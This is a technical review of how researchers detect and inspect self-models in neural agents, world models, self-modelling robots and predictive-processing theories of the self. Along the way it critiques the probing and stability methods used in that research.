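Ye then added an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that pushed the network to make "I am acting" readable from its state, and compared two versions of the system. In the causal version, the network's state determined its actions. In the control, the actions were random noise with the same average, variance and smoothness over time. Accuracy reached 95.3% in the causal version and 91.9% in the control. Ye removed the auxiliary loss, froze all the weights and ran both versions for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the causal version but fell to 53.9% in the control, close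 to the 50% expected from guessing.

Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of itself only while that representation helps it predict. The experiment doesn't quite show this. The weights were frozen during those 5,000 steps, so the network couldn't learn to preserve a useful code or discard a useless one. The drop must therefore come from how the fixed network responded to its inputs and to its own drifting state. The results do support the claim that the code was far more stable when the network controlled its actions. In both versions, though, the network had the code because the auxiliary loss had forced it to form one.

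*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) deliberately used the same technique to improve a world model. Adding a probe loss made the player's vertical position, velocity and rotation easier to read from the model's hidden state, and the model's predictions drifted less over time. A high probe score in a network trained this way partly reflects the extra training.

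**Having acted recently.** Ye also tested whether the network retains any sign of its activity after it stops, labelling the 50 steps after each burst as "recently acted". Even with an auxiliary loss that rewarded this distinction, a probe recovered only 12.3% of those steps. Making the action 1.5 times as strong added 1.9 percentage points, while a more complex probe recovered only 1.4%. Ye calls this the encoding gap, meaning that the system uses its action to predict but does not represent it in a readable form.

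Ye closed much of the gap by giving the network one more input, a proprioceptive trace of how strongly it had been acting:

τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t − 1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

With the trace, the probe recovered 56.5% of the moments. The same training without the trace had failed, so Ye argues that a network needs a dedicated channel to carry its actions into its state. That seems right for this network, but the trace comes close to giving the probe the answer, because it is itself a fading record of recent action throughout the period the probe has to recognise. After a long burst at strength 1, the trace is near 1, and it then shrinks by 5% a step, to 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 after 50 steps. Training a probe on the trace alone would show how much the network contributed. The 56.5% also measures only recall, which doesn't count false alarms, so a probe that always answered "recently acted" would score 100%.

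The trace made almost no difference to prediction. Knowing the action removed 80.7% of the error with the trace and 81.1% without it, so the predictor could use an action without a readable record of it. This design makes that easy, because the predictor receives the current action directly and doesn't have to remember it. Ye's figures come from a single random seed, except in the comparison of ways to choose actions.

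Dreamer has one advantage over Ye's first network because its world model feeds every action into its memory, which already gives it the kind of channel that the trace provided. It is still unknown whether a probe could read "I acted recently" from that memory, since research on large model-based agents has mostly focused on other variables.

### What agents with a world model represent

Most studies of model-based agents test whether the world model represents the environment accurately. They provide evidence about self-models only because they happen to measure the agent's body too.

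In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined the latent states of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. TD-MPC2 learns a latent model from rewards and values without reconstructing images. LeWM learns to predict its own encodings without any reward and relies on a planner added afterwards. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by pushing a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. Nonlinear probes read positions and angles with an error of 0–7% in most conditions, where 100% is the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities, the error was 3–22%.

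Nearly all of these variables describe the body the agent controls. The one clear exception is the target's offset in the reaching task, and even that depends partly on the arm's position. The pole on the cart is harder to classify because it could count as either a limb or an object the agent is trying to balance.

The velocities are better evidence than the positions that a model computes something about its body, although the probes read them less accurately. A single image shows where the cart is but not how fast it is moving, so a model has to work out the speed from several images. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input from three images to one, the velocity error for TD-MPC2 and LeWM rose from roughly 10% to 130%.

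The models were much worse at predicting where the body would go. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider started each model from a real situation, gave it a list of actions and compared the latent states it predicted with those it inferred from the real images. For the cart and pole, the predicted states explained 64% of the variance after ten steps in DreamerV3, and only 30% in TD-MPC2, but both agents could still solve the task from images. The test actions came from a random policy, whereas He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was most reliable close to the agent's own behaviour. If the same is true of these models, the test understates how well they predict the body's movements in normal use.

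An agent's position can be extremely easy to read. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) repeated the original experiment with LeWM in a world of two rooms joined by a door. A linear probe explained 99.8% of the variance in the agent's position, and the agent's action could also be decoded linearly from the change in latent state it caused. The second result matters more for a self-model because it connects what the agent did with how its position changed.

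A near-perfect probe score for the position of an agent's body may be weak evidence of learning, because the position may already be easy to read from the raw pixels. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes on both models explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the position of the player's paddle, but a probe on the raw pixels explained 99.89%. For the ball's horizontal position, the raw-pixel probe did worse than always guessing the average, while the probes on the models explained 85% and 81% of the variance. The results are therefore better evidence that the models learned to represent the ball, which is part of the environment, than that they learned to represent the paddle, which is the agent's body.

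Zhang also changed the activity of IRIS along the probes' directions. A shift along the paddle direction altered the predictions about 16 times more than an equal shift along the ball direction, which suggests that the model relies heavily on the paddle's position. The experiment measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the imagined paddle moved to the right place or whether an agent would have acted differently. Zhang also did not compare these shifts with shifts in random directions.

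**Imagined futures.** Researchers can also decode a world model's imagined futures into images. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with DreamerV2 in a game where the agent collects food from two patches that gradually run out. Over 50 imagined steps, the images preserved the layout of the area and showed the patches changing colour as the food ran low. Both are facts about the environment, and the researchers judged them by eye.

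Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found failures that involve the agent. They froze the world models of five agents and let an unrelated policy play inside them. DreamerV3's model lost the ball, DIAMOND's lost the player's own paddle, and STORM's didn't respond properly to actions. When the agents' own policies played, the imagined games looked consistent. So although Zhang read the paddle almost perfectly from DIAMOND (in a different game, from a separately trained model), that result doesn't show whether the paddle stays in an imagined future.

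STORM is the most informative case, because a self-model should include the effects of the agent's actions. The agent won its real games by an average of 18.7 points out of a possible 21. Lu and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside STORM's frozen world model, and that policy lost every game by the maximum of 21. With DreamerV3, which was already a weak player, the score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and with DIAMOND it fell from 19.7 to −9.6. One explanation Lu and colleagues offer is that a world model only has to be useful near the agent's current behaviour while training keeps correcting it with fresh experience. Freezing the models partway through training gave this explanation mixed support. Each of the five agents came from a single training run.

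MuZero's model is harder to read because its training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble what is on the screen. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that when the model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, its hidden states usually drift away from those it produces by encoding the real observations. A probe trained on encodings of real observations may therefore fail on predicted states, even if those states still contain the information in another form.

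Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into images. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the decoded positions stayed accurate for several moves ahead. Decoded images of Atari games were less accurate, especially for small moving objects. The ball in Breakout was missing even when the model only encoded the current screen. As the model predicted further ahead, the objects the agent controls, the paddle in Breakout and the player's character in Ms. Pacman, blurred just as the ghosts did. Accuracy fell sharply beyond five steps, which is as far ahead as the model was trained to predict.

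Training the decoder with the agent may have made the hidden state keep visual detail that MuZero would otherwise have dropped, so an ordinary MuZero agent may represent its body even less clearly. Adding the decoder had little overall effect on how well the agents played.

Guei and colleagues also measured something closer to self-prediction. They compared the policy MuZero output from an imagined state with the policy it output after encoding the real situation at the same point in the game. The mismatch generally grew as the model looked further ahead, although in Breakout it sometimes shrank. So MuZero's predictions of its own choices, like its predictions of the board or screen, tend to get worse the further ahead it looks. Its search can correct some of these errors, which helps explain how it plays well with an inaccurate model.

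The table sorts what these studies examined by whether it describes the agent or its environment.

| Study | Systems | About the agent | About the environment | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, LeWM | Position, angles and velocity of the body | Offset of the target | Probes |
| *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* | LeWM | Position, action just taken | – | Probes |
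| Zhang | IRIS, DIAMOND | Own paddle | Ball, score, opponent's paddle | Probes, changes to activity |
| Fonseca and colleagues | DreamerV2 | – | Food patches and layout | Decoded futures |
| Lu and colleagues | DreamerV3, DIAMOND, STORM and two others | Own paddle, response to actions | Ball | Decoded futures |
| Guei and colleagues | MuZero | Own pieces, paddle or character; own policy | Opponent's pieces, ball, ghosts, bricks | Decoder, error measures |

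This is weak evidence for a self-model. It comes from board games, Atari games and simple simulated bodies, and the agent column of the table mostly lists the current position of something visible on the screen. None of these studies looked for the agent's knowledge or traits, or for a label that marks an input as the agent's own. None of them altered a representation of the agent and then checked whether the agent behaved differently in the real game.

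### Picking out controllable inputs by design

Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, built an agent that has to find out which of its inputs it controls. MARTI-5 is a symbolic system with no neural network, and it plays Pong and Breakout from the 128 bytes of the game's memory. It picks the 10% of inputs that change most and tests each one as a candidate for "self". For an input w and an action a, the test is:

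PMI = log₂ [ P(wₙ | aₙ₋₁, wₙ₋₁) / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures, in bits, how much more predictable an input becomes when the agent takes its last action into account. MARTI-5 keeps an input as part of itself if its average PMI is at least 1 bit, which is equivalent to doubling the probability. Suppose a racket moves up, moves down or stays still with a probability of one third each. If the agent's action fully determines the outcome, taking the action into account raises that probability to 1. The PMI is then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so MARTI-5 keeps the racket. The opponent's racket moves the same way whatever the agent does, so its PMI is near zero and MARTI-5 discards it.

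The test works like agency gain, but with probabilities instead of squared errors. It also has the same weakness, which is that an agent that always takes the same action learns nothing about what it controls. But MARTI-5 uses the result to choose its actions. One part of the system picks a desirable next situation for the whole game, and another works out which action would move the "self" input to where it should be in that situation. The agent lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 15.8 for an earlier version that could not separate itself from the world. DQN, a neural-network agent from 2015, won by 20.

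An inspector doesn't need a probe to find MARTI-5's self-model, because the design stores it in a known place. Pivovarov and Shumsky expect the objection that the system merely locates the agent. They answer that there is nothing more to a self in an Atari game, and that richer bodies would produce richer self-models. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing, because an agent that can handle objects also controls things that aren't part of its body. A stick held firmly in a robot's hand responds to motor commands as predictably as the hand does, so it would pass the same test.

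## How can a robot's model of its own body be inspected?

Robots with a separate self-model module are the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can enter any set of joint angles, draw the body shape that the module returns and compare it with the real robot. If the robot's planner calls the module before every movement, the robot's behaviour clearly depends on it too. Most controllers have no such module, so an inspector first has to find the self-model, if there is one.

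### From simulations to shapes

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out how its own limbs were arranged. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for 15 candidate self-models that could explain the readings. Each candidate was a small simulation of limbs joined in a particular arrangement. The robot then chose the movement on which the candidates disagreed most, much as Ye's network chose its actions. After 16 rounds, it used the best candidate to devise a way of walking. When part of a leg came off, the robot used the same process to find a model with a shorter leg, and then a new gait.

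The engineers considered using a neural network for the self-model but preferred explicit simulations, partly because anyone can see whether a simulated robot has its legs in the right places. The robot couldn't make that check itself, but disagreement among its candidate models was a rough substitute. Across 30 experiments, sets of candidates that disagreed more also tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.425.

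One of the engineers, Hod Lipson, later led a group at Columbia University that switched to neural networks and found a way to keep the model visible. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 3D scans of an arm with four joints. Given a point in space and the four joint angles, the network outputs the signed distance from that point to the surface of the arm. To see the whole body in some pose, the researchers query many points and draw the surface where the distance is zero, which takes about 2.4 seconds. Columbia Engineering quotes Lipson describing the robot's self-image as a "gently flickering cloud" around its body.

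Chen and colleagues also did something close to probing. They kept the part of the network that processes joint angles, added two small layers on top, and trained only those layers to predict the position of the arm's tip. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for the same architecture trained from scratch. A network could compute the tip's position from the joint angles without any self-model, but the comparison suggests that this one had already learned part of the computation when it learned the shape of the whole body.

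### Damage as a mismatch

When the body changes, the model's prediction stops matching what the cameras record. Chen and colleagues compare the predicted shape with scans of the arm at the same joint angles, before and after a change, and treat a large rise in error as a sign of damage.

To find out what has gone wrong, they run the model backwards. They search for the joint angles â whose predicted shape lies closest to the observed body S:

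â = argmin_a D(predicted shape at a, S)

D is any measure of the distance between two shapes. The researchers then compare the inferred joint angles, â, with the angles the controller commanded. In one test, they unplugged a motor so that its joint stayed at 90°. The inferred angle for that joint was near 90° whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. In another, they fixed a plastic stick to the arm's tip. The inferred angles still matched the commands, so the motors were working and the shape must have changed. The method assumes that only one of these two faults has occurred.

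After training on about 50 new observations, which took roughly eight minutes, the model matched the altered body, including the stick. So this self-model, like MARTI-5's test, treats a firmly attached stick as part of the robot. Nguyen and colleagues describe human body schemas as similarly flexible, but only for tools that are continuous with the body. A body schema cannot include the pointer moved by a computer mouse, although the pointer would pass MARTI-5's test because it responds to every action.

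A single ordinary camera can be enough to inspect a robot's model of its own body. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a network that predicts how much of the body lies at each point and how visible that point is. A renderer turns these predictions into a silhouette, and training compares it with the silhouette in the camera image. When the researchers replaced one link of the arm with a bent one, the two silhouettes visibly differed, and further training made them match again. One view contains little information about depth, so a bend towards the camera might hardly show until the arm turned.

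*Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* presents a model that moves the robot's surface with eight "neural bones", whose sizes and connections it learns. Giving each bone its own colour also lets an inspector see how the model has divided up the body.

Chen and Tan measured how inaccurate a robot's body model can be even when it matches images well. They compared two models of the same simulated arm that had identical surfaces and differed only in their joint axes, the lines about which the joints turn. One set of axes came from fitting images, and the other from measurements of how the arm's tip moved. The models' scores on a standard measure of image quality differed by only 0.55 decibels, and changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored higher. But the model fitted to images misplaced the tip by an average of 34.19 mm,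 compared with 2.49 mm for the other.

Checking whether a model can solve its own planning problems doesn't expose the fault either. For both models, Chen and Tan's planner found joint angles that put the predicted tip about 0.03 mm from its target. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, its tip missed the target by 7.6 mm for the model with image-fitted axes and by 2.3 mm for the model with measured axes. An inspector who looks only at pictures of the self-model will catch a broken motor or a missing limb, but may miss an error of a few centimetres in where the hand will go.

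### Learning which body is one's own

Lipson's robot arms were alone in front of the camera, so any body in view was their own. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* shares the scene with another agent, and nobody labels either body for it. It can tell the two apart because its own outline in the current frame must fit its current joint angles, while the other agent's outline fits them only by accident. A robot based on active inference, a theory of perception and action, has tackled a related problem in front of a mirror.

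Segmentation software extracts two outlines from each frame, one of the robot and one of the other agent. The system then recentres and rescales both to reduce the influence of each body's position and apparent size. One encoder turns the robot's 29 joint angles and its heading into a unit vector f. Another turns each outline k into a unit vector g_k. The system computes the similarity s_k = f · g_k for each outline and picks the one with the higher score as the robot's.

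Training has to make these similarities meaningful without labels. It begins by blending the two outlines from a frame into a single vector:

g = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂, where α_k = exp(s_k / 0.003) / [exp(s₁ / 0.003) + exp(s₂ / 0.003)]

Dividing by 0.003 exaggerates small differences. If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.89, the first outline gets a weight of 0.97. The system then takes a batch of 32 frames and minimises a contrastive loss, which rewards it for telling pairs that belong together from pairs that don't:

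L = −(1/32) Σ_i log [ exp(f_i · g_i / 0.01) / Σ_j exp(f_i · g_j / 0.01) ]

The loss is low when a frame's joint angles match that frame's blended outlines better than they match the blended outlines from the other 31 frames. Only the robot's outline changes with its joint angles, so any weight on the other agent's outline makes the right frame harder to recognise. Training therefore gradually moves the weight to the robot's outline.

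The researchers tested the method on real footage of the robot beside a human, from a set of 25,667 frames, and on 9,000 simulated frames of the robot beside an identical one. The system chose correctly 99.69% of the time beside the human and 99.50% beside the identical robot, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging the two similarities instead of weighting the outlines lowered accuracy to 75.09% and 95.78%. GPT-5.5, given the scene and the joint angles but no training on the task, scored 43.05% and 61.67%.

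Beside a human, the system could succeed by learning what a robot looks like. That would not work beside an identical robot, so the 99.50% result is better evidence that the system relies on joint angles. But the test was easy because the researchers made each pair by drawing outlines at random from two separate pools. The robots never blocked or reacted to each other, and their poses would usually have differed. Two identical robots moving in step would produce the same outline, and joint angles could not tell them apart. A harder test would need to include identical robots in nearly the same pose.

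The 99.69% is also the best result among several settings that the researchers compared on their validation frames. The method works, but its accuracy is sensitive to tuning. Using vectors of 32 numbers instead of 16 cut accuracy to 93.4%, and replacing 0.003 with 0.3 cut it to 68.8%.

The two similarities are available in every frame, which is their most useful feature for an inspector. They amount to an explicit label for which body is the robot's own. The studies of Dreamer and MuZero did not look for such a label.

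### The ghost in the body model

The robot trains its 3D body model on the outlines it has picked as its own. As in Hu and colleagues' system, a renderer turns the model's predictions into an outline, and training reduces the squared difference between that outline and the one the robot picked.

To see how much the body model depends on the robot correctly telling itself from the other agent, the researchers replaced some of the robot's outlines with the other agent's. They measured overlap as the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the two cover together.

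| Outlines showing the right body | Overlap with the true body | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 | 0.0024 |
| 90% | 0.867 | 0.0037 |
| 80% | 0.770 | 0.0084 |
| 70% | 0.716 | 0.0119 |
| 60% | 0.522 | 0.0191 |
| 50% | 0.107 | 0.0280 |

With the outlines that the robot had selected for itself, the overlap was 0.902, as good as with perfect labels.

When only a few labels were wrong, the model kept the robot's shape but added a faint "ghost" body around the other agent. This happens because the model is trained to minimize squared error. If 10% of the labels outline the wrong body, the best prediction for a pixel that is always inside the other agent's outline and never inside the robot's is 0.1, so the model puts a faint body there. As the share of wrong labels grows, the ghost becomes more solid and the robot's own body fades.

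At 50%, a pixel that always lies inside the robot and one that always lies inside the other agent would both get a prediction of 0.5. The overlap measure counts a pixel as body only if its prediction passes 0.5, which probably explains why overlap falls sharply between 60% and 50% while the squared error rises more evenly. The drop to 0.107 therefore exaggerates how suddenly the model breaks down. The ghost helps an inspector because a mistake about which body is whose appears as a shape in the wrong place.

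The robot also used the model to act. In 50 attempts to reach a small lamp, it searched for joint angles that the model predicted would bring its hand to the target. In 44 attempts it got within 100 mm, close enough to switch the lamp on. The average best distance was 51.3 mm. When it had to pass its arm through a hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 settings. The model represents the robot's shape but not forces or balance, so the researchers had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's whole-body movements.

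### Looking for a self in neurons that stay the same

In 2026, Lipson's laboratory studied controllers with no body model to query. The researchers reasoned that the self persists more than any other part of experience as skills and tasks change, so they looked for it in the part of a network that changes least as a robot learns new things.

The main subject was a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints. It learned by a model-free method, and its policy had two hidden layers of 150 neurons. The robot learned to walk, then to spin on the spot, then to bob up and down, and repeated the sequence for up to 50 cycles. At each switch, the researchers changed the reward but kept the policy's weights.

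They then fed the same set of recorded situations, drawn from all three behaviours, to the policies from different stages of training. For each neuron i, this gives a vector a_i with its activity in every situation. The co-activation of two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

R_ij = cos(a_i, a_j)

Two neurons count as linked if the size of R_ij is at least 0.7, and neurons connected through such links form a group. The researchers called the largest group in each layer "self-like" and pooled all the others as "task-like".

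To follow neurons from one behaviour to the next, they matched each neuron in one policy with a neuron in the next, using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A neuron's persistence score p is the average of two cosine similarities, one between its activity before and after the switch, and the other between its patterns of co-activation with the rest of the layer before and after. The percentage change is 100(1 − p), so a neuron with a persistence of 0.8 has changed by 20%.

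Over 916 switches in ten training runs, task-like neurons changed by 16.9 percentage points more than self-like ones. As a control, the researchers trained robots on a single behaviour, using the same phase schedule. Those networks showed little or no gap in the first layer and a small one in the second, so extended training does not produce the full effect by itself. The researchers also found a similar gap in a simulated six-legged robot and a simulated robot arm, although they set the linking threshold at 0.55 for one and 0.9 for the other.

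The gap is consistent across switches, with a standard deviation of only 3.1 points, but part of it may come from the matching method. In a large group of neurons with similar activity, each neuron has many near-duplicates, so the method can find it a good match even if the network has reorganised. The single-behaviour control doesn't rule this out, because its first layer contained no equally clear group.

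The researchers also tested whether the stable group matters for learning. In one experiment, they froze the incoming weights of either some self-like neurons or an equal number of task-like ones, then trained the robot on its next behaviour. Freezing self-like neurons worked slightly better than freezing task-like ones, by a median of 1.6% of the evaluation window over 594 matched pairs. In another, they reset up to 40 neurons per layer, erasing what they had learned. Resetting self-like neurons did slightly more harm, by a median of 0.6% over 504 pairs.

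These effects are small. When the researchers resampled their data, the freezing result kept its direction 92.7% of the time and the lesion result 91.3%, though a rank-based comparison gave more than 99% for both. The freezing result is also close to what would be expected from stability alone, since freezing weights that would hardly have moved has little effect on the robot.

### Does stable mean self?

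The robot's body stayed the same across the three behaviours, but so did the flat floor, the friction, gravity and the simulator. The researchers left these at their default values so that nobody could attribute the result to a specially tuned environment. Neurons that encode how a foot grips this floor would therefore be as stable as neurons that encode the length of the leg. Neurons that do general processing useful for all three behaviours would be equally stable.

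The researchers reject the objection that they found only a generic shared core. They argue that neurons which keep working together across behaviours cannot be encoding the output for just one of them, and they think these neurons probably help coordinate a stable, body-centred representation of the robot's own state and dynamics. This argument rules out a code for a single task, but a generic shared core would also be active across behaviours. The measurements show which neurons group together and how much they change, but not what they represent, so "shared subnetwork" is a safer name than "self".

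Changing the robot's body but not its world would help to show whether the stable group represents the body. Between phases, an experimenter could lengthen a leg or add weight to the torso while keeping the floor and gravity the same. If the group represents the body, it should reorganise, or its activity should shift in a way that lets a probe read the new leg length. If neither happens, the group probably encodes the world or some general skill. Making the floor more slippery without changing the body should leave a body model largely unchanged.

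The same experiment shows a problem with using stability to identify the self. If the body keeps changing and the world does not, the most stable neurons should be the ones that encode the world, and an experimenter using this criterion would label them the self. The criterion can identify the robot only if the experimenter has already made the robot the only thing that stays constant.

Some walking robots already have to cope with changes in their bodies. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) treats joint limits, motor strength and mass as hidden variables φ, which the controller estimates from its recent history h as φ̂ = f(h). The weights that compute φ̂ can stay fixed while φ̂ changes with the body, so a good self-model may be a fixed mechanism that produces changing estimates. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*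 (2026) lists controllers that estimate a property of the body and a property of the world together, namely the mass of a load and the friction of the ground. An inspector can test such a robot by adding a load and checking that the mass estimate rises while the friction estimate stays the same, then changing the floor and checking that only the friction estimate changes.

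## How do predictive-processing theories represent the self?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain predicts its own sensory input and learns from its errors. Several of its theorists think the brain infers a self in the same way that it infers a cup or a passing car, as a cause of its sensations. They disagree about what the inferred self contains, and therefore about what an inspector should look for in an artificial agent that works on the same principles.

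### Perception as prediction

The brain receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin and inner organs, and has to work out what in the world or the body produces them. These causes are called hidden because the brain has no direct access to them. A generative model describes how hidden causes produce sensory input. The brain can use this model to guess a cause, predict the input that cause should produce, and compare the prediction with the input that arrives. The difference is the prediction error.

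How much an error should change the guess depends on precision, the inverse of variance. Suppose the brain estimates some quantity as μ, with precision π_μ, and a signal x arrives with precision π_x. If the uncertainty in both follows a normal distribution, the best new estimate is:

μ_new = μ + [π_x / (π_x + π_μ)] (x − μ)

A sharp signal moves the estimate most of the way to x, and a blurred one hardly moves it. Past evidence matters too. Hohwy and Michael point out in *Why should any body have a self?* that even a large error should barely change an estimate already based on a thousand samples.

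These theories arrange the generative model in levels. Low levels deal with fast, local events, such as a flash of light, and high levels with slower and more general ones. Predictions travel down the levels, and errors travel up until a level can explain them. Apps and Tsakiris (2013), in *The free-energy self*, describe two classes of neurons, one for predictions and one for errors.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston brought these ideas together under a single quantity, the variational free energy:

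F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here o is the observation and s is a possible hidden state. The belief q(s) is the probability the brain currently gives to each state, and E_q is the average over states, weighted by that belief. The generative model p(o, s) is the probability that a state and an observation occur together. It equals the prior p(s), the probability of the state before the observation, times the likelihood p(o | s), the probability of the observation in that state.

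Suppose a light vanishes for an instant, either because the viewer blinked or because a hand they didn't notice passed in front of the lamp. Each cause has a prior probability of 0.5. A blink produces such a short gap with probability 0.8, and a hand does so with probability 0.2, so the joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. If the brain stays undecided, with q = 0.5 for each cause, F is 0.92. If it assigns the blink a probability of 0.8, the correct answer by Bayes' rule, F falls to its minimum of 0.69.

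*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* rewrites the formula in a way that explains why:

F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the correct answer. In the example it falls from 0.22 to zero. The second term is surprise, the negative logarithm of the observation's probability under the model. It stays at 0.69 whatever the brain believes about the cause, but acting can reduce it by bringing in different observations. A person who expects a sound to come from the left can move the radio there. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between the generative model and sensory input.

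Dreamer trains its world model to minimize a closely related quantity, built from the model's errors in reconstructing images and predicting encodings. The main difference is that Dreamer's actor is trained to maximize reward, while an active-inference agent acts to make its predictions come true.

### The self as a hidden cause

Hohwy and Michael argue that a system that keeps its prediction error low over the long run will come to represent its own body, because the body is one of the causes of its sensations. When a person blinks, for example, a brain that correctly explains the missing light has modelled a small part of itself, since the blink happens in the person's own body. Similarly, if a chair starts to creak, the best explanation may be that the person sitting in it has put on weight.

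Some causes of behaviour lie deeper than others. A person may blink because of a puff of air or because something frightened them, and the brain needs a model of fear to tell the two apart. Someone who keeps leaving parties early may be turning into an introvert or becoming depressed, or the parties may have got worse. Hohwy and Michael compare such traits to seasons such as winter, which nobody sees directly but which explains many cold days. On their account, the self is the deep causes of behaviour inside the agent, including its traits, desires and intentions, and the self-model is the brain's representation of them.

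Much of this work draws on Thomas Metzinger's concept of the phenomenal self-model. *Consciousness in active inference* quotes his definition of it as the content of the conscious self, made up of current bodily sensations, the present emotional situation and whatever one experiences oneself thinking. In *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, Limanowski and Blankenburg (2013) explain that the brain's model of the world centres on the body because only the body supplies it with a constant stream of internal signals. They also explain that the self-model is "transparent", meaning that the system using it cannot recognise it as a model. People therefore experience being someone without noticing that they are representing someone. Transparency also prevents an infinite regress, in which a complete self-model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on.

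Limanowski and Blankenburg translate this into a generative model with the minimal self at the top, as the single cause that predicts everything the body senses. Metzinger denies that such a self exists and holds that there are only self-models. Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans partly agree. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Letheby and Gerrans, "Self unbound"*, they think the brain represents a simple, enduring self because this is useful, although the representation is false. Hohwy and Michael hold that the self is real because the traits and desires that cause behaviour are real.

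An inspector mostly doesn't need to settle whether a self exists. Even if there is no self, an arm has a length and an agent has measurable habits, so a self-model can still represent them correctly or incorrectly.

### The body in space

Apps and Tsakiris ask how people recognise their own face, voice and limbs. They propose that the brain treats its own body as the object most likely to be "me". An efference copy of a motor command is one source of evidence for this, and any agreement between the senses can also contribute. They think general-purpose brain regions that combine the senses are enough, without regions that specialise in the self.

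One predictive-processing theory of the self is partly an attempt to explain the rubber-hand illusion. An experimenter hides a participant's real hand, puts a dummy hand in view and strokes both at the same time. Participants typically feel the touch on the dummy and start to treat it as part of their body. When asked where their real hand is, they judge it to be closer to the dummy than it is.

Precision weighting gives a prediction for the size of this error. Suppose proprioception puts the real hand at 0 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and vision puts the dummy at 15 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The precisions are 1/16 = 0.0625 and 1. If the brain assumed that both signals came from the same hand, its best estimate would be:

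(0.0625 × 0 + 1 × 15) / 1.0625 = 14.1 cm

Participants would then feel their hand almost exactly where they see the dummy. However, Limanowski and Blankenburg report that participants usually place their hand several centimetres closer to the dummy than it really is, but not in the same position as the dummy.

The estimate is far too high because it takes a common cause for granted. Suppose instead that the brain gives a common cause a probability of 0.2 and averages the two possible answers:

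0.2 × 14.1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.8 cm

This is about the right size. It is only a rough check, because "several centimetres" would also fit a somewhat higher probability.

The brain would have to work out the probability of a common cause from the evidence, and the positions alone are strong evidence against one. The combined noise of the two signals has a standard deviation of √(16 + 1) = 4.1 cm, so a gap of 15 cm is 3.6 standard deviations. If an unrelated object could be anywhere within a metre, this gap is about 77 times more probable with separate causes than with a common one. The timing of the strokes matters so much because, if the odds were even to begin with, the matching strokes would have to be about 19 times more probable under a common cause to raise its probability to 0.2.

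The same numbers give a predicted shift of 8.5 cm for a dummy hand 10 cm away and almost none for one 20 cm away. That drop is probably too abrupt, since Limanowski and Blankenburg cite a study in which the illusion weakened gradually with distance. The average across people might still fall gradually, because people differ in how well they sense their hand's position.

The calculation is also hard to reconcile with a claim that Limanowski and Blankenburg make about predictive coding, the version of the theory in which errors travel up through the levels. They call it a "winner takes all" strategy, in which the brain adopts the one model that best explains its input. A brain that only chose between one cause and two would place the hand at 0 cm or at 14.1 cm, never in between. They answer that the brain keeps its overall model of a single, unified body and adjusts only some features, such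 as where the hand is. This allows for partial shifts, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any shift could count as an adjusted feature. They regard the flexibility of the free-energy account as an advantage. Apps and Tsakiris acknowledged in 2013 that the evidence had so far done little to support or refute the wider principle.

Movement usually breaks the illusion. If participants try to move and see the dummy stay still, the brain can't explain away the failed prediction. Experimenters therefore have to keep them from moving.

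### The body from within

In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) base the self on interoception, the sensing of signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat, blood pressure and breathing. They argue that the brain predicts these signals mainly to regulate the body, and only secondarily to find out its state.

Anil Seth illustrates the difference in Nautilus with a fielder catching a cricket ball. Expert fielders move so that their angle of gaze to the ball keeps rising, but at a steadily decreasing rate, which brings them to the ball without their having to calculate where it will land. They perceive something closer to how catchable the ball is than to where it is. Seth argues that an emotion similarly registers how well the body is keeping quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that supports life. Seth and Tsakiris use this idea to explain why people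 do not experience themselves as objects, and why the self seems so stable.

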